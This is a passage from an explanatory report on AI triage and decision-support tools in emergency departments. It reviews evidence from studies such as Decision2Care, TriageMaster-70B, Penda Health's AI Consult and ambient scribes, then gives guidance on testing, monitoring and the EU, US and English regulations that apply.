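Only the last comes close to the half-second response that HL7 recommends. A slower tool can still work as a second reader, the role that Wong and Wong propose. The nurse chooses a triage level and saves the form, and the software checks it while the next patient sits down. If its level differs from the nurse's, someone has to find the first patient again, so the software should raise an alert only when the difference matters.

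Decision2Care (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*) is fast because it writes no text. It uses a decision model, which gives a probability for each listed answer to a question, such as what the diagnosis is or whether to order a test. A simple program then takes the most probable action, adds the result to the patient's information and runs the model again.

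The team tested Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. With a decision model called Jev, it named the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. The slower agents scored 86.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Four physicians had earlier correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of similar admissions, and Decision2Care scored 84.6% when the team adjusted its result to the same mix of diseases. Decision2Care cost about a quarter of a cent per patient, compared with 4 to 15 cents for the slower agents.

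For the woman with chest discomfort, differences in accuracy between diseases matter more than average accuracy. Decision2Care recognised pulmonary embolism in 92% of cases, more than any of the slower agents, but it recognised heart attacks in only 69%, compared with 83% to 86% for the slower agents. Only 15 patients had pulmonary embolism and 13 had heart attacks, so either result could be due to chance.

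The 2.2 seconds include only computing time. The scans and blood test results were already in the record, while a real patient would wait an hour or more for them. Every patient in the study also had one of the 12 diseases, unlike most people who come to an emergency department. The study therefore shows that software can assess a finished work-up very quickly, which is a different task from triage.

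A triage decision would be simpler than a work-up and probably faster. Each work-up took an average of 14 requests to the decision model, at about 0.16 seconds per request, so a single question about urgency could be answered within half a second. It is less clear whether the answer would be good enough. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 decision models for apps that advise people on their symptoms. The best model triaged 72.1% of invented cases correctly and agreed with an existing algorithm in 56.1% of real ones. The models were better at identifying emergencies early, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Bontrup concludes that they should not replace existing triage software but could shorten the questioning.

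### Language models on live patients

Nearly all of these results come from past records. Only one study in the August 2026 survey of 46 papers by Srirag and colleagues collected its data alongside live care, and the survey found no instance of use in a working emergency department.

The survey leaves out a few systems already in use. One is the language model that the San Diego team added to its sepsis alert, described earlier, which reads the notes of current patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes another program, which reads triage notes as nurses write them and predicts admission. When it predicted that a patient would go home, it was right 89% of the time.

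The pilot of TriageMaster-70B, which Wang and colleagues built from an open DeepSeek model, is the closest thing to a live test of triage advice. The model estimates whether a patient with chest pain has an acute coronary syndrome, using only the patient's account, medical history and vital signs. After testing it on 16,428 past patients, the team connected it to the information systems of four Chinese hospitals in late 2024. Physicians there entered the details of 512 new patients and saw the model's estimates.

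The model identified 96.7% of the 164 patients who had the syndrome and correctly ruled it out in 92.3% of the others. (No whole number of patients out of 164 gives 96.7%, so the paper contains at least a small reporting error.) At these rates, about 86% of its warnings were right. But almost a third of the patients had the syndrome, because the hospitals were large referral centres. Where only 10% of people with chest pain have it, about 58% of the model's warnings would be right.

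The physicians' final classification matched the model's in 89% of cases, but without their initial judgments, we can't tell how often the model changed their minds. Wang and colleagues report that the model was 39% faster than cardiologists, but the cardiologists were reviewing written cases afterwards. At a triage desk, 2.2 minutes is more than half of a four-minute assessment. A nurse could start an ECG in that time, which would show some heart attacks directly. The model may be more useful in rural clinics without an ECG machine. A randomized trial is under way.

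Hospitals are moving faster outside the emergency department. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a US cancer centre is introducing an AI voice agent on its nurse triage phone line at all eight sites. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to nurses by nearly two-thirds. This result measures nurses' workload and doesn't show whether callers with urgent problems reached a nurse in time.

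A hospital that uses a language model also has to decide where to run it. Many of the strongest models are available only through their makers' servers, so patient data leave the hospital. TriageMaster-70B and the European assistant that Yuksel describes run on the hospital's own computers. Wang and colleagues say that a compressed version of their model can run on a powerful desktop computer. Compression can change a model's answers, so a hospital would need to test the version it plans to use.

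### Background checking in Nairobi

The best evidence on how a language model affects care comes from primary care clinics in Kenya. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes as they type. Clinicians had to click a button to run an early version, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The current version runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the complaint or the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician can choose to open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

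Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the tool's timing mattered. When it checked the notes only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda chose GPT-4o for its speed, judging that a slower model with better reasoning would reply too late to be useful.

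In a study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study. The physicians judged care from the written record, so the tool could have made care look better than it was if it prompted clinicians to write fuller notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomized trial of patient outcomes that assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again rated the notes as better.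 The tool may still have helped some patients; a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026) says it caught a child's condition that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Experts judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red warnings safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

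These results are hard to transfer to an emergency department. The Kenyan clinicians were choosing a diagnosis and treatment, mostly for patients with minor illnesses. They have three years of training and no physician beside them. A triage nurse has a few minutes, mainly to decide who goes first. The number of warnings would also be a problem. By the end of the first study, 35% of visits still initially produced a red warning, which at 240 arrivals a day would mean 84 interruptions at the triage desk. Checking each field in the background could still work if red warnings appeared only for dangers such as a missing oxygen saturation reading in a breathless patient.

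GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might give better advice. It would not by itself persuade clinicians to follow it.

### Notes written from the conversation

Automatic note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. It is meant to reduce the time physicians spend typing, and it gives no advice about urgency.

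*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, 2026) covers 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where 100 senior physicians could choose to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot. When they used it, they spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on notes during the shift and 9.1 seconds more afterwards. The notes were about 6% shorter, so automatic drafting doesn't necessarily lengthen them.

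Preiksaitis calculates that the tool would save a physician 24 minutes per shift if the physician used it for all 20 patients. In practice, physicians used it in 18.2% of visits, which would reduce the average saving to about 4.4 minutes per shift.

The physicians chose when to use the tool, and they used it more often for younger and less urgent patients and for video visits. The analysis adjusted for these differences, but simpler cases might still explain some of the saving. One of the study's checks shuffled the tool's use at random among each physician's own patients, but this can't rule out that explanation because shuffling would remove the apparent saving whatever its cause. The physicians' other computer work, such as entering orders, provides better evidence against it. That work hardly changed, whereas it should have shrunk too if they had simply used the tool for easier patients.

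Physicians differed greatly in how long they spent on notes, and these differences accounted for 39% of the variation between visits. The tool saved a similar amount of time for frequent users (71.6 seconds) and for the rest (64.2 seconds). A department could therefore gain most by finding out why so many physicians leave it off.

The study measured time and length, but didn't check whether the notes were correct. Related evidence suggests that accuracy needs checking. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. It found that 42% of the summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Most errors were minor, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer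 errors. Drafting a note from speech is also a different task from summarising a record.

Omissions were most common in the patient's account and the examination findings, where a physician would record that the woman was grey and sweating. An error the physician doesn't catch also becomes part of the record, where a deterioration model or another language model may later use it as if it were correct.

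The Stanford drafts would also come too late for triage nurses. They appeared minutes after the recording ended, which is fine for a physician's note, but a nurse has to choose a triage level before calling the next patient.

### A detail that moves patients down the queue

Reading free text also exposes a model to the way staff describe patients. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested this in a paper published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. They paired past emergency patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient should go first, then added a detail to the record and asked again (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026).

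In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons in which language models chose which of two patients would deteriorate. When no extra details were added to the patient descriptions, the models chose correctly well above half the time. Describing the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Each figure is the worst result for any model and hospital, and the effect varied widely between models.

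Stigmatizing descriptions did more harm than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This gap isn't purely an effect of wording, because some of the paired descriptions also differ in content. For example, "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe patients in different medical situations. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skewed language models' decisions.

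Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts in the Dallas study. That result may not hold for other models, since Lee and colleagues report biases by sex and race. Age can also matter. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* tested a language model on pairs of children. The model correctly chose the more urgent patient almost 90% of the time when that patient was the infant, but only about half the time when it was the adolescent.

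The Dallas team compared pairs of patients instead of a full waiting room, and no nurse saw the answers. A nurse might correct some of these errors but could also make the same ones, because staff tend to take frequent visitors less seriously too. The nurse's agreement would then seem to confirm the model's mistake.

Deleting such details from the record before running the model would prevent some of these errors and cause others. Heroin use that day matters if a patient is drowsy, and several visits in a month may mean that earlier physicians missed something. It might be safer to run the model with and without the detail, and to ask a nurse to look again whenever including the detail lowers the patient's priority.

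## How should a hospital test, introduce and monitor a tool, and what does the law require?

Several earlier recommendations depend on numbers that a hospital lacks when it buys a tool, such as how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the nurse. The hospital can collect many of these numbers before any nurse sees the tool's advice, and the rest while only a few nurses see it.

### Seven steps, each with a reason to stop

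The limits in the last column are suggestions that no trial has tested. A hospital should set its own limits before it starts, because a team that has spent a year on a tool can easily explain away a bad result.

| Step | What to measure | Result that should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe the existing work | Triage times, queue before triage, interruptions, who acts on each level | Triage nurse already busy more than 85% of the time at peak hours |
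| 2. Run the tool silently | Missed critical illness, alerts a day, missing inputs, response time | Tool misses more critically ill patients than nurses do |
| 3. Rehearse in simulation | Time per case, wrong advice caught, right advice rejected | Nurses choose the right level less often with the tool than without |
| 4. Start in one area or on one shift | The measurement sheet below | Triage still 30 seconds slower after a month, or any serious harm linked to the tool |
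| 5. Train the remaining staff | Whether each nurse can override, spot missing data and work without the tool | More than one nurse in ten fails a check |
| 6. Expand | The same sheet, compared with areas still waiting for the tool | More patients leave unseen than in the areas still waiting |
| 7. Review | Accuracy, use and benefit | No measurable benefit after a year |

The limit in the first step comes from the earlier queue model. If one nurse takes 4 minutes per patient and is busy 85% of the time, patients wait an average of 23 minutes for triage. Adding 15 seconds per patient raises the average wait to about 40 minutes, so a department this busy needs another nurse before it adds software.

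In silent running, the tool runs on live patients but its output is hidden from staff. This tests the tool on the real data feed, including problems such as late vital signs and misread complaints that a test on tidy past records can miss. It also gives the hospital its only chance to compare the nurses and the tool on the same patients before the tool's advice influences anyone.

The run has to last long enough to include a fair number of seriously ill patients. A department with 200 visits a day, 2% of them involving critical illness, sees 120 such patients in 30 days. If the tool flags 80% of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be about 7 percentage points higher or lower. Extending the run to 90 days reduces that margin to 4 points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the critically ill, however, the margin is still 13 points after 90 days, so the hospital should also test the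 model on a few years of past visits. In their review of triage models, Ashour and colleagues call for checking calibration in each patient group before routine use.

Reviewers should then study a sample of cases where the nurse and the tool assigned different triage levels, without knowing which of them assigned which level. If they review 200 charts and side with the tool in 120, the tool is right in about 60% of disagreements, give or take 7 percentage points, which is enough to support showing its advice earlier. At five minutes per chart, the review takes about 17 hours.

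Hidden scores raise an ethical problem. Anyone who sees a high score for a patient in the waiting room will feel obliged to act, and the run will then no longer be silent. The hospital should decide in advance either that nobody looks at the scores until the visit is over or that one clinician checks extreme scores and records every intervention.

For the simulation, nurses can work through invented patients in a test copy of the EMR, some with the tool and some without. The cases should include wrong advice, a missing oxygen saturation and a tool that stops responding halfway through. According to AHRQ, Kaiser Permanente's team plans to use comments from nurses and physicians to decide how its tool presents risk and where it fits into triage. As with PE Dx, staff may not use a tool on a shift even if it did well in simulation.

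The safest time to start is a quiet weekday shift with an extra nurse. Because such a shift is the least like those that cause trouble, the tool should also work well on some busy evenings before the hospital expands its use. A department with two triage desks can use the tool at one and compare the two on the same day, provided that patients go to whichever desk is free.

The first group of nurses needs training before they start using the tool, and the others can learn from that group's experience. The best teaching cases are local ones that the tool got wrong during the silent run. The hospital should not judge the tool on speed in the first weeks, but the safety limits apply from the first patient.

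Withdrawing a tool also changes the work. Nurses who have relied on its advice for two years may miss more patients once the tool is gone, so the hospital should keep filling in the measurement sheet for some months afterwards.

### A measurement sheet

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Triage duration | Median and slowest tenth, from first entry to saved level | Omits work done before the nurse opens the form |
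| Time to first assessment | From arrival, not from triage, to first contact with a physician or advanced practitioner | Waits at each level can change because the mix of patients has changed |
| Undertriage | Share of critically ill patients graded level 3, 4 or 5, with overtriage beside it | Monthly numbers are small |
| Patients leaving unseen | Share of all arrivals, including those who leave before triage | Rises with crowding, whatever the cause |
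| Overrides | Separate rates for raising and lowering urgency, with a chart review of followed and overridden advice | No single rate is good or bad |
| Results by patient group | Undertriage and waits by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Records often lack ethnicity or language |

The average wait at each triage level can fall even though nobody is seen sooner. Suppose a tool moves the healthiest level-3 patients, who used to wait longest at that level, down to level 4. The average wait at level 3 falls, and if those patients wait less than level-4 patients usually do, the average at level 4 falls too. The sheet should therefore also give the average wait for all patients.

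Monthly undertriage figures fluctuate because the numbers are small. If nurses usually miss 24 of the 120 critically ill patients who arrive each month, chance alone will often produce anything from 15 to 33 misses. Quarterly figures are steadier. In the meantime, a senior nurse can read the charts of all 24 missed patients, which may reveal a pattern long before it shows in the rate.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

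Comparing the months before and after a tool is introduced is the simplest way to judge it, but this can mislead because staffing, ward capacity, the viruses in circulation and, as in the Yale study, the seasons also change. Hospitals are also likely to buy tools after a bad spell, and a department with unusually poor figures one quarter will probably improve the next, with or without a new tool. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

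A comparison department helps a hospital estimate a tool's effect. Suppose average length of stay falls from 310 to 290 minutes in a department that starts using a tool in April, and from 310 to 296 minutes in a similar department without it. The hospital can attribute at most 6 minutes of the 20-minute reduction to the tool, because the other 14 would probably have happened anyway.

A stepped-wedge rollout builds this comparison into the schedule. Every department eventually gets the tool, but a random draw decides the order.

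| Department | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Drawn second | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Drawn third | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Drawn fourth | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

In its simplest form, the analysis fits this equation to the results:

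*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *θ* × *x*ᵢₜ + error

Here *y* is the average result, such as length of stay, in department *i* during period *t*. The term *a* accounts for lasting differences between departments, and *b* for anything that affects all of them in the same period, such as winter. The variable *x* is 1 when the department has the tool and 0 otherwise, so *θ* is the estimated effect of the tool. In the April example, *b* would account for the shared fall of 14 minutes and *θ* for the other 6.

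The design has weaknesses. An event that hits only one department still distorts the result, and the equation assumes that the tool works fully from the first day, although nurses need time to learn it. Four departments can also start in only 24 orders, so the result most favourable to the tool would have about a 1 in 24 chance of turning up by luck. The trial of septic shock alerts described earlier had only four departments. Kaiser Permanente, with 21 departments, could start seven at a time in about 400 million ways.

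A hospital with one department can switch the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Randomizing individual patients, as Spangler and colleagues did with groups of patients waiting for an ambulance, produces more comparisons. But it cannot properly measure waiting times when patients assessed with and without the tool queue for the same doctors. Nurses may also apply what they learn from the tool to patients whose advice is hidden. The Swedish team planned for this by checking whether decisions made without advice improved as the trial went on.

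### Drift

Drift is a change in the data or the patients that makes a model less accurate after launch. The cause may be as trivial as an EMR update that renames the oxygen saturation field, so that the model treats every patient's reading as missing. The mix of patients also changes, for example when a nearby hospital closes its children's department.

Checks on inputs find the first kind within a day. The software can count how often each item is missing and how many patients receive each recommended level, and alert the tool's supervisor to a sudden jump. Checks on outcomes take longer. Adding up the predicted probabilities for a month gives the number of critically ill patients the model predicted. If it predicted 120 and 150 arrived, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Such a gap can appear even if the AUROC has not changed.

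### Feedback: when good advice makes a model look bad

A tool's results can change because staff act on its flags, as well as through drift from outside. Suppose a deterioration model flags 500 of 10,000 patients. During silent running, 100 of the 500 deteriorate, as do 50 patients the model did not flag. After launch, staff treat flagged patients earlier and prevent 60 of the 100 deteriorations.

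| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 50 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 44% |

The model is as good as before and is protecting 60 people, but both measures of accuracy have fallen sharply. A hospital that looked only at those measures might withdraw the model.

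Retraining the model on the new records could do more damage, because it would then estimate the risk for patients like these at 8%. If the alert threshold is 10%, it would no longer flag them, staff would stop treating them early, and the 60 deteriorations that early treatment had prevented would happen again.

Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with a high admission forecast would be admitted anyway, and physicians admit 15 more because of the forecast. The forecast now appears to be right for 75, although the patients were no sicker. A triage model retrained on recorded acuity levels has the same problem, because nurses chose many of those levels after seeing its advice.

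The most reliable remedy is to keep hiding the advice for a random share of patients. In the example, hiding it for a tenth would leave 50 flagged patients without an alert, and 10 of them would deteriorate instead of 4. That is serious harm to six people for the sake of accurate statistics, so hiding the advice is defensible only while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Sweden's ethics authority allowed the dispatch trial to enrol patients without asking them first, and patients could withdraw afterwards.

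Another remedy is to judge the model by a measurement taken before treatment can affect it, such as the first vital signs used in the Swedish trial. At a minimum, the hospital should log whether staff acted on each alert so that analysts can separate treated from untreated patients, although the treated patients will usually be sicker.

### Tools that hospitals updated or switched off

The Swedish trial also provides an example of routine monitoring. A committee tracked how closely the risk scores matched the early warning scores patients later received, without considering who had seen the advice. Early in the trial, the committee suspected that the match was getting worse, and the team retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. The team updated it again in June 2024, when the second dispatch centre joined.

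In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's first sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was producing spurious alerts, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Another team found that alerts from the same model at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% in the pandemic's first weeks, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of those patients were sicker, so false alarms do not explain the whole rise, but nurses still had far more alerts per patient to handle.

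### The European Union: high risk, but not yet in force

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as "high-risk", a category for which the Act reserves many of its strictest duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that prioritises emergency department patients without assessing or diagnosing them. Leaving the final decision to a nurse does not change the classification, because human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

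The draft also classifies software that sets priorities for ambulances as high-risk, which would cover a tool like the Swedish one. It excludes software that estimates healing times for bed management, so an admission forecast used only to plan beds may also fall outside the high-risk category. A hospital that used that forecast to decide who is seen first would be changing the tool's purpose and could take on the developer's legal duties.

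Hospitals do not have to meet the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. For medical devices and other regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, the date is 2 August 2028. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) says this group includes medical devices of roughly Class IIa and above, meaning all but the lowest-risk class.

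An acuity tool that gives advice about individual patients may well be such a device, and lawyers could disagree about when the rules start to apply to it. The Commission's draft puts triage tools that are devices under the product rules, which suggests August 2028. Osborne Clarke thinks both sets of rules apply in parallel, which could mean December 2027. The draft is not binding, so a cautious hospital would write the earlier date into its contract. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move most AI duties for devices into medical device law.

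Tools already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Hospitals should ask vendors whether they count retraining as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Once the rules apply, the hospital itself will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, manage the data it receives and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The hospital will also have to tell its staff about the tool, inform patients subject to AI-assisted decisions and keep logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for the comparisons described above, because a hospital needs more than a year of logs to compare one winter with the next.

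The developer is mainly responsible for the screen's design. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a design that lets the people overseeing the tool understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A triage form that forced nurses to accept the recommended level would not meet these requirements.

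Two rules already apply. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the law has stated since July 2026 that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. In exceptional cases, the July regulation also lets hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not suffice. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This rule gives European hospitals a legal basis for some of the group comparisons on the measurement sheet but does not require them to make any.

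### The United States: which tools are medical devices?

US law exempts some decision support for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption has four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about the patient or from the literature.
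3. It supports the professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Emergency tools have the most trouble meeting the fourth criterion. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the Food and Drug Administration considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias.

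Its examples of devices include alerts for sepsis or stroke, software that checks ECG reports and blood results for heart attacks, and alerts based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The guidance has no example of a tool that recommends a triage level. Such a tool might pass the first criterion, since the FDA does not normally count one set of routine vital signs as a pattern. But a nurse with four minutes and other patients waiting can hardly review how a random forest reached level 3, so the tool is probably a device. This is uncertain because the FDA has still not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding. Forecasts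 used only to manage admissions may fall under a separate exemption for administrative software.

If a tool is a medical device, its maker usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it, and a hospital should ask to see that authorisation. When a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital will struggle to judge whether a triage tool contributed unless it has stored what the nurse saw.

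For software to stay exempt from regulation as a medical device, the FDA recommends that it come with plain-language information on its purpose, its inputs, how its makers developed and tested it, and which patients it suits. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient, and show the most important information first to avoid overloading the user. These recommendations are sensible for a triage screen whether or not the tool is regulated as a device.

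### The United States: transparency in certified record systems

A second set of US rules applies to the EMR. Hospitals need certified record systems to take full part in some federal payment programmes, so most vendors seek certification. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer decision support have had to meet the transparency requirements of a 2024 rule known as HTI-1.

An EMR vendor that supplies a predictive tool must let selected users at the hospital see 31 items about it, including its purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, the data behind it, its accuracy in outside tests, checks for fairness and the schedule for updates. The vendor must also publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks. For a tool from another company, the EMR must provide a place to record the same 31 items, but the EMR vendor does not have to fill them in.

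The rule has little effect on the triage screen because it does not require the EMR to show this information beside each recommendation. Certified systems must let users give feedback on rule-based advice and export that feedback with the action taken, the user and the time. This logging requirement does not cover predictive models, which make up most of the tools discussed here, so a hospital that wants such logs for a triage model has to require them in the contract.

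These requirements may not last, because in December 2025 the federal office responsible for certification proposed removing the information requirements for predictive tools as part of broader deregulation. Hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it, and ask vendors for the information even if the rule no longer requires it.

### England: a safety case before launch

England has two mandatory safety standards for health software used in the National Health Service (NHS). DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they still apply when a hospital buys a tool that has device approval.

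The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital needs its own officer, log and safety case because many hazards depend on how its staff work. The manufacturer can test whether the software handles a missing oxygen saturation correctly, but only the hospital knows that its nurses often enter the reading ten minutes late.

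The team might record in the hazard log that the tool treats a missing oxygen saturation as normal and recommends level 3 for a patient who belongs at level 2. They rate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, add a control, such as a "not calculated" message, and record the evidence that the control works. The standards do not prescribe a screen design, but the hospital has to defend the one it chose. Silent running and simulation can supply much of the evidence.

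After launch, the hospital must still record safety incidents and reassess the risks when the software changes. Retraining the model should count as a change. The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before machine learning was common at triage, and neither specifically requires checks for drift or feedback. NHS England has been reviewing them. Until it adds such checks, a hospital can list drift and feedback as hazards in the log, with the measurement sheet as the control.
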